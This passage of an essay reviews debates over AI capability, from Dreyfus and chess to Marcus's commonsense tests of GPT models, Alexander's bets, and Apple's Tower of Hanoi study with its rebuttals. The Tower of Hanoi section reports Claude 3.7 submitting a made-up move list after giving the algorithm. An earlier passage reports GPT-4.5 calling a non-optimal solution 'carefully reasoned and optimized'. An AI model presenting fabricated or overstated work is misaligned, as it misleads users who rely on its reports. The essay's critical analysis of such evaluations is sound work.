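He was right that skill at chess would not bring general intelligence. He had warned against assuming that a technique's success in one area, such as proving theorems, must reveal something about another, such as understanding language. Deep Blue could do none of the other things on Kasparov's list. Simon had claimed in 1973 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In August 1997, Simon and Munakata wrote that computers remained "far behind people" in complex everyday settings.

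In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (Ensmenger, 2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues that the fast searching that won computer chess tournaments drew researchers away from ideas with wider uses and produced little theory. People did lose interest in chess as a sign of intelligence once machines were good at it, an instance of the AI effect. The mathematician Claude Shannon foresaw this in 1950, when he wrote that a chess machine would force people either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Narrowing it was sensible here, because the machine had shown that top-level chess did not require the wider abilities people had assumed it did.

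The researchers Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh later assessed several famous predictions about AI and found Dreyfus remarkably far-sighted for 1965, and often right for the right reasons. They credited him with expecting the optimism to fade and with seeing how much trouble ambiguity would cause. They thought he erred by pushing his claims to extremes and by failing to foresee that researchers would invent new methods. They also thought that the computer scientists of the day had reasons to doubt an outsider with no expertise in AI, but should have become less certain of their own forecasts.

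This assessment seems right about the fading optimism but too generous to Dreyfus about chess. It counts in his favour that decent chess computers were still a long way off in 1965, yet Greenblatt's program was playing good tournament chess within about two years. It also describes Dreyfus as very knowledgeable about current work, whereas Papert showed that he relied mostly on early papers from a single anthology. And a person who always answers "not soon" will be right about most ten-year periods for any difficult technology. Dreyfus deserves more credit than such a person because he explained where the difficulties lay, but the accuracy of his timing is not much evidence of insight.

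### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus thought his opponents were making a mistake that Bar-Hillel called the first-step fallacy. Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's definition of it as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" with AI at the end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell lists it as one of four fallacies that make people overconfident about AI. Her examples include Deep Blue, which admirers hailed as the first step of an AI revolution, and GPT-3, which some people called a step towards general intelligence.

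The comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is persuasive because everyone knows that trees stop well short of the moon, but nobody in 1965 knew where the methods of AI research would stop. Papert preferred a comparison with the Wright brothers, whose first aeroplane stayed up for twelve seconds. The flight was a failure if measured by distance, but the brothers had worked out how a pilot could control an unstable machine, and later aeroplanes built on that. Early results can look much the same whether or not the method behind them will lead further.

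Of Mitchell's two examples, Deep Blue had chess knowledge that was useful only for chess, while GPT-3 has had successors that hold conversations, write software and prove theorems, using a similar kind of network and much more training. In 2021 Mitchell listed conversational companions among the long-promised technologies that had proved harder than expected, but within about two years they were ordinary products. They can also discuss literature and history at length. Kasparov thought a computer would need that ability to win at chess, although these systems did not acquire it through chess.

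Calling GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence was therefore closer to the truth than saying the same of Deep Blue. This does not make the inference Mitchell criticised sound, since someone who calls every impressive result a first step will sometimes be right. But observers at the time could have checked that GPT-3 could already translate, answer questions and write simple code, while Deep Blue could not have played checkers without new programming.

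## Common-sense questions put to GPT-2, GPT-3 and their successors

Critics of GPT-3 asked whether a language model could keep track of the details of an ordinary situation, such as how many things are on a table. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, had already put such questions to its predecessor, GPT-2, and reported the answers in January 2020 in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*.

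GPT-2 continued any text a user typed, so Marcus tested it by writing the openings of sentences for it to finish. It completed a sentence about growing up in Athens with "Greek" and one about Rome with "Italian", although nobody had given it a list of countries and their languages. It did worse with less famous places, writing that someone from Mykonos spoke fluent "Creole" and someone from Hamburg spoke fluent "English". When Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as five.

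Marcus credited GPT-2 with strengths such as fluent grammar and an ability to stick to a topic, but judged that it had "no idea what it is talking about". Because GPT-2 had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, with no built-in knowledge of grammar, space, time or objects, he treated it as a test of the philosopher John Locke's idea that the mind learns almost everything from experience. He wrote that researchers had given this idea "every advantage in the world" and that it had so far failed, so it was time "to consider investing in different approaches".

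This was a fair description of GPT-2. But the conclusion about the method assumed that GPT-2 was close to the best the method could do, which soon proved false. Within months OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had a similar design but 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns) instead of 1.5 billion. A 2020 forum post, *Is GPT-3 Capable of Reasoning?*, reports that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's questions well. The prompt began by telling GPT-3 that the user was talking to the physicist Stephen Hawking, which may have helped.

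### Marcus and Davis test GPT-3

In August 2020 Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published new examples of GPT-3's failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article in MIT Technology Review. In one prompt, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed removing the door and cutting it in half with a table saw.

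They also published every test they had run, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, so another researcher, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but warned that these totals were "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled well, keeping no record of them. They told other researchers not to use the collection to measure progress.

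Few critics are this open about their methods, and the full list makes the published failures look less damning. GPT-3 was given most of the prompts twice, at different settings of "temperature", which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. At zero, the model always picks the word it rates most probable. GPT-3 gave the table saw answer at zero. At the other setting it suggested taking the table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. For a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, the success came at zero, where the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. At the other setting, the story drifted to the Cremation Association of North America. The article printed the worse answer in both cases.

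Some of the marking was also harsh. In one story, a diner with no spoon tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses, and GPT-3 continued it by having the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, even though the story's premise was already unrealistic.

### Whether any prompt works

Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer who had early access to GPT-3, thought that failures like these were often the tester's fault. Gwern wrote that sampling, or generating text from the model, "can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". A child can easily fail an IQ test on purpose but is very unlikely to ace one by accident, so a low score from a child who dislikes the psychologist is weak evidence of low intelligence. GPT-3's scores could depend just as heavily on how the tester prompted it. In OpenAI's paper,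 it scored below chance on a benchmark about the meanings of words, but better prompts raised its score above 70%.

The maxim applies the earlier point, that inability is harder to establish than ability, to prompts. But taken literally, it would make every claim of inability untestable. Following it also makes lucky successes more likely, because a tester who tries twenty wordings of a yes-or-no question will probably get the right answer at least once by chance.

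In a dispute over nonsense questions, a new prompt changed GPT-3's answers but left much unsettled. Kevin Lacker, a programmer, found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions as readily as sensible ones, saying for instance that the sun has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was only predicting how the AI character in the conversation would behave. He added an introduction saying that the AI answers "yo be real" to nonsense, with a couple of examples, and GPT-3 began to reject such questions.

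Arram Sabeti tried a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones, so Lacker's result had not shown that GPT-3 couldn't tell them apart. But Sabeti also found that it sometimes relied on the wrong cues. It rejected a question about how a hard drive works, and he noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "How" questions fixed that. It also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, probably because one of the nonsense examples mentioned Hawaii and rainbows.

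Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. To test this, he took a similar prompt from the forum LessWrong and added a third possible answer, "I don't know". GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets, and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. Both questions are odd but meaningful. When he tried some of his questions with the prompt's original wording, GPT-3 still rejected the ones it had rejected before. Davis concluded from this small sample that GPT-3 sorted the questions better than chance but not reliably. That conclusion fits Sabeti's results well and is more useful than simply saying that GPT-3 can or can't sort them.

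### Alexander's retest

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that disputes about AI kept repeating the same cycle. Someone releases an impressive model, and a critic shows that it fails at a trivial task and says the task needs true intelligence. Then a bigger model does the task, and the critic finds a slightly harder one. To support this, he gave Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3.

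The newer model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the marking was. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of 6 on prompts that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, including half a mark for a story about a lawyer whose suit is stained.

| Situation | Earlier answer | Answer in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | GPT-2: "five trophies" | "three" |
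| The language of someone who grew up in Hamburg | GPT-2: "English" | "German" |
| Keys left in a pub before going home | GPT-2: on "that old genie in a little tower in England" | "in my purse" |
| A table wider than the doorway | GPT-3: cut the door in half | Remove the table's legs |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a stylish bathing suit | GPT-3: wear the bathing suit to court | Wear it, though it is not normally appropriate |

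Alexander thought some of the remaining errors came from the wording. When he asked directly where keys left on a table in a bar would be, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar. He accepted that Marcus might still be right that language models lack something people have, but argued that none of the published failures identified what it was, because a later model soon got most of them right. In 2023 another blog reader gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts, and it answered every one correctly.

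### Marcus's reply

Within a day, Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepting that the models had improved but denying that the underlying problem had gone away. He and Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that had got worse. They therefore reran the whole set in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus 2022). GPT-3 now succeeded on 40 of 80 prompts, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020, but it also did worse on some. In 2020 it had correctly worked out that six frogs on a log become seven when two leave and three join, but in 2022 it answered five.

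They were right about Alexander's method. A model's answers vary from run to run, so even an unchanged model would seem to improve if someone retested only its failures. The table and cigarette questions were two of Alexander's four clear successes, but the 2020 model had already passed each at one of its two settings.

Their own comparison has problems, though. Two years earlier they had called this collection's totals meaningless and warned against measuring progress with it, yet they now used it to argue that progress had been slight. With so few prompts, chance could easily hide a true improvement of fifteen percentage points. They also marked strictly, failing one answer about the diner without a spoon only because it suggested a fork as a last resort. They did report that bizarre answers had become much rarer, which the percentages barely reflect.

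Marcus also suspected that OpenAI had added his published examples to its training data, which outsiders could not check because the company kept that data secret. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar question alongside each of the GPT-2 prompts, and he found no sign of it. That is reasonable evidence against simple memorisation, although he did not publish the extra questions. Contamination is a more serious concern for GPT-4's perfect score, since by then people had been discussing the prompts in public for up to three years.

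Marcus's complaint about access was justified. An OpenAI executive had promised him and Davis priority in 2020 but never followed up, and they had to rely on favours until the model opened to everyone in November 2021. Marcus said that with so few tests they could form at best "a pretty good hunch" about a system like GPT-3. The limited access explains why their sample was small and unsystematic, but a hunch is much weaker than the claim in the article's subtitle that GPT-3 "has no idea what it's talking about".

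Marcus's most important reply was that he and Davis had used particular strings of words only to illustrate a general weakness in understanding the physical and social world, and that correcting a model's responses to those strings does not fix the weakness. He wrote that the "overall goalposts have remained the same" since he and Davis set them out in a book that went to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

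### What would have counted against him

Marcus is right that a general claim about a weakness in language models can be true even if later models correctly answer the questions he used as examples. But he also needed to say how a model without that weakness would behave.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. The bet would not have tested much, because two experts who spend a day looking for mistakes will find some in almost any system, whether or not it has a good model of the world. It also set no error rate and included no comparison with people. When Alexander put the same questions to a five-year-old, she got 73% right against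 GPT-3's 63%, and few people would conclude from her mistakes that she had no understanding of the world.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made an even safer claim in *Will future deep learning models...*, writing that even if each larger model avoided the blunders of the one before, this would not show that the models were approaching general intelligence. He has a point, because a list of blunders is a poor measure of general intelligence, but for the same reason the blunders are poor evidence against it.

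Marcus was more careful when others pressed him. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he said he had only ever called the failures evidence, not proof. He put the chance that AI would need a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%. He also said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if a "GPT-10" that was just a bigger GPT-3 could read whole novels, watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and say when to laugh.

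That test is demanding, but a model could pass it. The condition that the model be just a bigger GPT-3 is harder to apply. Current models can discuss novels at length, but their developers have also added other kinds of training, and many models use tools. Marcus can say that these additions are the new approach he asked for, and Alexander can say that the models are plainly descended from GPT-3. They could have avoided this disagreement by listing in advance which additions would count as a new approach. Marcus gave one example, a language model as one component of a larger system with a separate memory for symbolic statements, but most of what developers have added falls between that and pure scaling.

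Marcus's standard did stay the same, as he said, in that he always wanted reliable understanding of the world, but the evidence that models fell short of it kept changing. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests of everyday stories in 2020, pictures of body parts in 2022, maths and science problems in 2023, and rhyme and metre in 2024. Moving on to harder tests makes sense, but a failure on an undergraduate maths problem can't show that a model still loses track of cookies on plates.

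### The bet on images

Alexander made a $100 bet in June 2022 with a commenter called Vitor. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often put the right things in a picture in the wrong arrangement. For example, it put lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Alexander thought a few months of research would solve such problems. Vitor thought they went to "the very heart of the issue", because the system had no real model of the world.

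They agreed on five prompts, including a raven with a key in its mouth and a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if the best model could get at least three right in every detail by June 2025, with ten attempts at each. They named Gwern to judge any disagreement.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) recounts how the bet was settled. In September 2022 Alexander announced that he had already won because Google's Imagen had got three out of five right. Readers objected, and a professional data-labelling team that marked the pictures gave Imagen only one. In January 2024 the same team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. On 1 June 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

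Vitor clearly lost, under terms he had accepted, but Alexander's other forecasts did less well. He had predicted that the problems would take a few months to solve and that DALL-E 3 would solve them by being bigger, but they took three years. The bet also did not test whether size was responsible, because it allowed any kind of image model. Alexander's early announcement is a good example of judging a result generously because one expected it, and the dispute ended well only because other people judged the result.

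Marcus, who had recently cited an Apple study of puzzle-solving in support of his own view, accepted the result. But in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he objected to Alexander's opening claim that AI would "master image compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He argued that five prompts that had been public for three years could not show that. He asked GPT-4o for a row of five figures that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also reported a failure, on a more complicated picture of a fox. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This prediction is better than his GPT-4 bet because it has a date, though he did not put a number on "easy to find".

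### Surprising failures as evidence

Kaj Sotala, one of the researchers who had assessed Dreyfus's predictions, made a more careful argument from failures in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025). He was sure that developers could train models to do any of the tasks he listed. He was worried because models that could do much harder things had not picked up these simple ones along the way, which suggested that they were bad at handling anything new. For the same reason, he wrote, later success on these tasks would provide "zero evidence" that the models were approaching general intelligence.

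One of Sotala's tasks was a sliding puzzle on a three-by-three board with six pieces and three gaps. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 made illegal moves, and pieces vanished from its diagrams. GPT-4.5 offered a 30-move solution and called it "carefully reasoned and optimized". The shortest solution takes 15 moves. Each move shifts one piece by one square, and the six pieces have to travel a total of 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 15 squares, so nothing shorter is possible. When Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm and then wrote a program that found the 15-move answer. Sotala saw Claude's failure to use this ability unprompted as part of the problem, since a person facing a new situation doesn't usually get a hint about which method to use.

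The argument is sound up to a point. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that language models have this general weakness, and expects a given model to fail an easy puzzle only 10% of the time. If a failure would raise the probability of the weakness to 70%, then a success must lower it, because the two results have to average out to the original 50%:

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × p = 50%, so p ≈ 48%

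A surprising failure is therefore much stronger evidence than an expected success. An expected success is still some evidence, and ten independent successes on fresh puzzles would lower the probability to about 29%. Only success on the published puzzles can provide no evidence, because developers might have trained on them. Sotala's claim remains testable as long as people keep trying new puzzles of similar difficulty and he says beforehand how many failures he expects.

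To his credit, Sotala said he would change his mind if larger models went back to generalising better at the rate they once had. He had been 70% confident that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, would not change his assessment, but he lowered this to 30% at most after readers argued with him. Some of them also reported that OpenAI's newer reasoning models o3 and o4-mini could solve the sliding puzzle, and that o3 did so by writing a search program without a hint. He had expected models to keep improving at mathematics and programming while producing few novel results. AI systems have since proved important new theorems, which counts against his prediction of few novel results, although he did expect them to do well in mathematics.

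### Failures documented in 2026

The original questions about trophies, cookies and grape juice stopped being useful in 2023, when GPT-4 answered all those Alexander had collected. The much stronger models of late 2026 should have no trouble with them either. Researchers now more often document answers that change when they should not. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many examples. Models may give a different answer when someone reorders the options, rewords the question or adds an irrelevant detail. Old information interferes with newer updates much more in models than in people. Models also give contradictory moral judgements when the wording of a case changes slightly.

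Song and colleagues report in their survey that GPT-3 mostly failed tests of whether a model can work out what another person believes, while GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of the standard versions but often fail when a researcher makes small changes. Those two models date from 2024, so the survey, published in February 2026, provides little evidence about the best systems at the end of 2026. Song and colleagues also describe several of these weaknesses as "fundamental" and trace them to the models' design or the way they learn. They may be right, but much of the evidence is the behaviour of particular models, as it was when Marcus drew his conclusion from GPT-2. People also have some of these weaknesses, such as being swayed by the order or framing of information, so those failures don't show that a model lacks something every human reasoner has.

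## The Tower of Hanoi study of reasoning models

Sotala had tried one sliding puzzle at one size. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published a more systematic test in *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Marcus cited around the time he lost patience with Alexander's bet. They gave models puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time and recorded where the models began to fail.

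The researchers chose puzzles partly because they suspected that contamination had inflated scores on mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, whereas human contestants did better. One explanation is that the models had seen the 2024 questions in training.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The team used four puzzles:

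- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, with a third peg to help, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one;
- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to change ends by sliding or jumping;
- River Crossing, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too;
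- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Most of the comparisons used matched pairs of models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without a long chain of thought before its answer, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has a reasoning model, R1, and an ordinary counterpart, V3. The team collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, and each answer could be up to 64,000 tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

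On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and wrote much less. On moderately hard puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, which the paper calls an "accuracy collapse". Claude in its reasoning mode solved the five-disk tower, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus used Apple's chart to put Claude's score at less than 80% for seven disks and close to zero for eight.

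A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail 25 times in a row about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.07), so 25 straight failures do not prove that success was impossible. Accuracy also fell to zero at different tower sizes for different models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of its eight-disk towers and first failed completely at nine disks.

Shojaee and colleagues found two other results more surprising. As the puzzles got harder, the reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were well below the token limit. The team also put a correct algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt, so that the model only had to follow it, but performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

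*The Illusion of Thinking* concludes that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Its results for moderately hard puzzles suggest that the extra thinking helps somewhat, so the word "illusion" in the title is too strong for these findings. The abstract on Apple's website ends with "crucial questions about their true reasoning capabilities", but a revised version of the paper drops "crucial" and "true". Buckner's warning about words like "real" and "genuine" applies here, since nothing in the experiment distinguishes true reasoning from any other kind.

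### Whether the answers were too long to write

The most widely shared objection was that the models had reached their output token limit. Alex Lawsen, who worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, made this objection in a comment he wrote largely with Anthropic's Claude Opus. The corrected version of *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that writing one move takes about 10 tokens.

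The solver must move every smaller disk off the largest one before moving it, then move them all back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Fits in 64,000 tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, if written once |
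| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

No model could therefore have passed with 13 or more disks, however well it reasoned. Twelve disks is borderline, because the prompt required the complete list of moves in both the thinking and the answer, and writing it twice would take about 82,000 tokens. Apple's team originally included towers of more than 12 disks but removed them in the revision.

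But the models collapsed at around eight or nine disks, where the list of moves takes up less than a tenth of the limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came about 40 moves, or 400 tokens, into the list. Lawsen concedes in the corrected comment that the collapse comes "well before these theoretical limits", and suggests instead that the models choose to stop early because they expect the answer to be too long.

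There is some evidence for that at nine disks and above. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, reran part of the experiment for *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). From nine disks on, Claude 3.7 wrote that the task needed too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working through it. This explains the shrinking chains of thought more simply than a fundamental limit does, and reading a few transcripts would have revealed it. It could also explain why Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves on a twelve-disk tower but got through more than 100 on a ten-disk one.

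Chan thought the behaviour was, if anything, "evidence of good judgment". That seems partly right. Preferring an algorithm to writing out a thousand moves by hand is sensible, but we would not credit a person with much judgement if they then submitted a made-up list as the answer.

### Small errors in long answers

A model might also fail simply because it had many chances to slip. Suppose it gets each token right 99.99% of the time, and one wrong token ruins the answer. The probability of an error-free answer of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of the ten-disk solution, is

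0.9999¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At 99.9% accuracy per token, the chance of an error-free output is less than 0.005%. Lawsen uses this calculation to warn against rigid marking, but objects to treating it as a fixed limit on models, because it assumes that a model can never notice and correct a mistake.

Slips at a constant rate would not produce a sudden collapse, though. An eight-disk solution is about twice as long as a seven-disk one, so the chance of solving it without a slip is about the square of the chance for seven disks. If Claude solved seven disks 80% of the time, it should have solved eight about 64% of the time, nine about 41% and ten about 17%. Even at 70% for seven disks, it should have solved nearly half of the eight-disk towers. It solved almost none, so a constant rate of slips cannot by itself explain the drop between seven disks and eight.

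Shojaee and colleagues also tried to rule out chance by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and the token a model ranks as most probable can still be wrong. It also makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one. In Blocks World, the same change lowered R1's accuracy from 44% to zero on a puzzle with just four blocks, so it seems to have hampered the model rather than made the test fairer.

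Chan argues that supplying an algorithm did not help the models because they already knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, as they showed by writing out the method unprompted, but had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of steps. Apple's team answered this kind of objection by repeating the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again the algorithm did not help. However, the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle involves trying every possible move and backtracking from dead ends. Following it by hand means doing the whole search, so the model had much more to do than "execute the prescribed steps".

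The Tower of Hanoi result is still valid as a finding about execution. These models could describe a procedure correctly but could not reliably follow it in writing for 255 steps. This matters to anyone who wants to use one for a long, exact job without checking the output.

### River crossings with no solution

Apple's paper mistakenly included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. Mathematicians had already published the result that, with a three-person boat, the puzzle can be solved only for five pairs or fewer. The paper reported using a three-person boat for all the larger puzzles, including those with six or more pairs, and counted every failure on them against the models.

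Lawsen pointed this out and added that the models had scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but his comment gives no example of a model doing so. An impossible puzzle provides no evidence about a system's ability, since every system will fail it.

In the revision, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, which have no solution. They acknowledged this only indirectly, writing that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at that size. They also replied that the mistake did not affect their main result, because most models had already failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 crossings.

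This reply is good on the collapse itself, but the team's explanation of the collapse is doubtful. They suggested that models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles on the web, but Chan found that solutions for three pairs are easy to find online under the puzzle's older names, "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Claude seemed to do much better when he used those names instead of actors and agents, and it sometimes gave the right answer even when its chain of thought had not reached it. He considered this the best argument for Apple's side because it suggests that some of the successes came from memory. It also suggests that invented names and a simulator are not enough to keep contamination out of a test.

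### A replication in smaller steps

If models fail only because the solution is long, they should succeed when asked for it in parts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked the model for a fixed number of moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. They ran ten trials for each tower size from three to ten disks.

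Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. It also wrote less per request once the towers became too hard for it, although no single request called for the whole solution. Both results count against the view that the models were only saving space. When the team had two copies of Gemini take turns, performance got worse, and the pair struggled from four disks up. They mostly made legal moves but kept returning to earlier positions.

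The instalments may have added a difficulty, because a model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out which stage it has reached, whereas one that writes the whole list can continue a pattern. The test was also small, with only one model and ten trials per puzzle size.

On River Crossing, the team used only puzzles that have a solution, and Gemini solved them with as many as 100 pairs, in up to 200 moves. The 100-pair puzzle was easy because its boat held four, so this result doesn't completely reverse Apple's. One pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time. Nobody is ever separated from their own agent, and 99 trips over and 98 trips back make 197 crossings. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and on these Gemini used the most tokens and succeeded least often. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues themselves say that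 the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty.

Gemini made nearly 200 correct moves in a row on one puzzle but could not reliably make 255 on another. Neither a general inability to keep going for that long nor a limit on answer length can explain both results.

### Paper, code and what counts as the model

Chan admitted that he almost certainly could not write out the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk solution by hand without a mistake, and said he would write a script instead. He wrote that, by the paper's logic, he lacks generalizable reasoning too. A reader of his post imagined an applicant for a secretarial job who has to copy out *Crime and Punishment* without an error, on five sheets of paper, in 15 minutes.

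Few people would conclude from such a test that the applicant could not write, or that someone who lost track of 255 moves in their head could not reason. The comparison is not exact, because the models had something like paper: they could write tens of thousands of tokens of notes before answering. They lacked a computer and a set of real pegs and disks, which would have shown them the current position at every step. The fair human comparison would be someone with a pen, plenty of paper and no disks, who fails if one move in the final list is wrong. Shojaee and colleagues tested no people, so their study does not show whether people's accuracy would also collapse at eight disks.

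Other researchers let the models write code or use tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give a firm figure. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, accepted Apple's data in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* but attributed the collapse largely to the lack of tools. According to the news site The Decoder, models in their experiments solved harder puzzles once they had tools. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, gave three ordinary models and their reasoning counterparts a Python interpreter and a scratchpad for Apple's puzzles. With these tools, the reasoning models did better than the ordinary ones across the range of difficulty, whereas Apple had found this advantage only on moderately hard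 puzzles.

Apple's team replied that allowing tools would have defeated the purpose of the test. A teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the student understands the method. Programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi are also common on the web, so a model that writes one may only be reproducing it from its training data. This is a fair objection to Lawsen's test in particular, and enthusiasts are often too slow to raise the same worry about contamination.

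But the comparison with an exam also counts against Apple's marking. A teacher testing understanding would give marks for a correct method, and would not fail students for one wrong step in a 255-step problem.

Chan asked why "the model" should mean the network alone, when products such as ChatGPT already come with a code interpreter. The answer depends on what someone wants to know. A company choosing software should test the whole product, including its tools, because that is what it will use. A researcher who wants to know whether a network can carry out a procedure in its own text has good reason to remove the tools. Both can be right about the same model because its capabilities depend on the conditions. Claude 3.7 could not reliably list the moves for eight disks unaided, but it could write a program that listed them for any number of disks. Claims that "AI" can or cannot solve the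 puzzle are misleading when they omit these conditions.

Models working without tools still have a limit. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that on tasks that need an exact chain of steps, leading models became less accurate as their written reasoning got longer, with a threshold at roughly 19 to 31 steps. It recommends handing such tasks to tools. The threshold must vary a good deal from task to task, since Claude 3.7 already managed most seven-disk towers, at 127 moves each. But the paper is evidence that Apple's team had found a real limit, even though they described it too broadly.

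### The verdict and the joke

Marcus called the paper "pretty devastating" to language models. He wrote that the chances of models like Claude or OpenAI's o3 reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning abilities at least as broad as a person's, "seem truly remote" if a billion-dollar system could not solve a problem that Herbert Simon had solved with AI in 1957. More than 150,000 people read one of his posts about it, and The Guardian published an adaptation whose headline referred to "puzzles a child can do".

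A patient child can learn to solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few disks, but the models also solved the small towers. Marcus acknowledged that many people fail with eight disks, but argued that people invented computers to do such things without error, so a machine meant to have general intelligence should manage them too. That is a reasonable standard for deciding what to rely on, but it differs from the standard for a child, and failing to match a calculator's reliability doesn't show that a system can't reason. Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the team was arguing that the models' process, as seen in their chains of thought, was "not logical and intelligent", not that models lack intelligence because they have limits. That claim is still much broader than the evidence from four puzzles.

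In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus answered the paper's critics one by one. He was right that the token limit could not explain failure at eight disks, and right to warn that success on a six-disk tower could give a false impression of mastery. He also called it a "huge vindication" that models could solve the puzzles with code, because he had long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic programs. The result fits his view, but it fits equally well with the view that models are like people, who also do long calculations better with a computer. The argument from Hanoi has turned out to be a poor forecast about AGI, because AI systems have since proved important new theorems, often with the help of tools.

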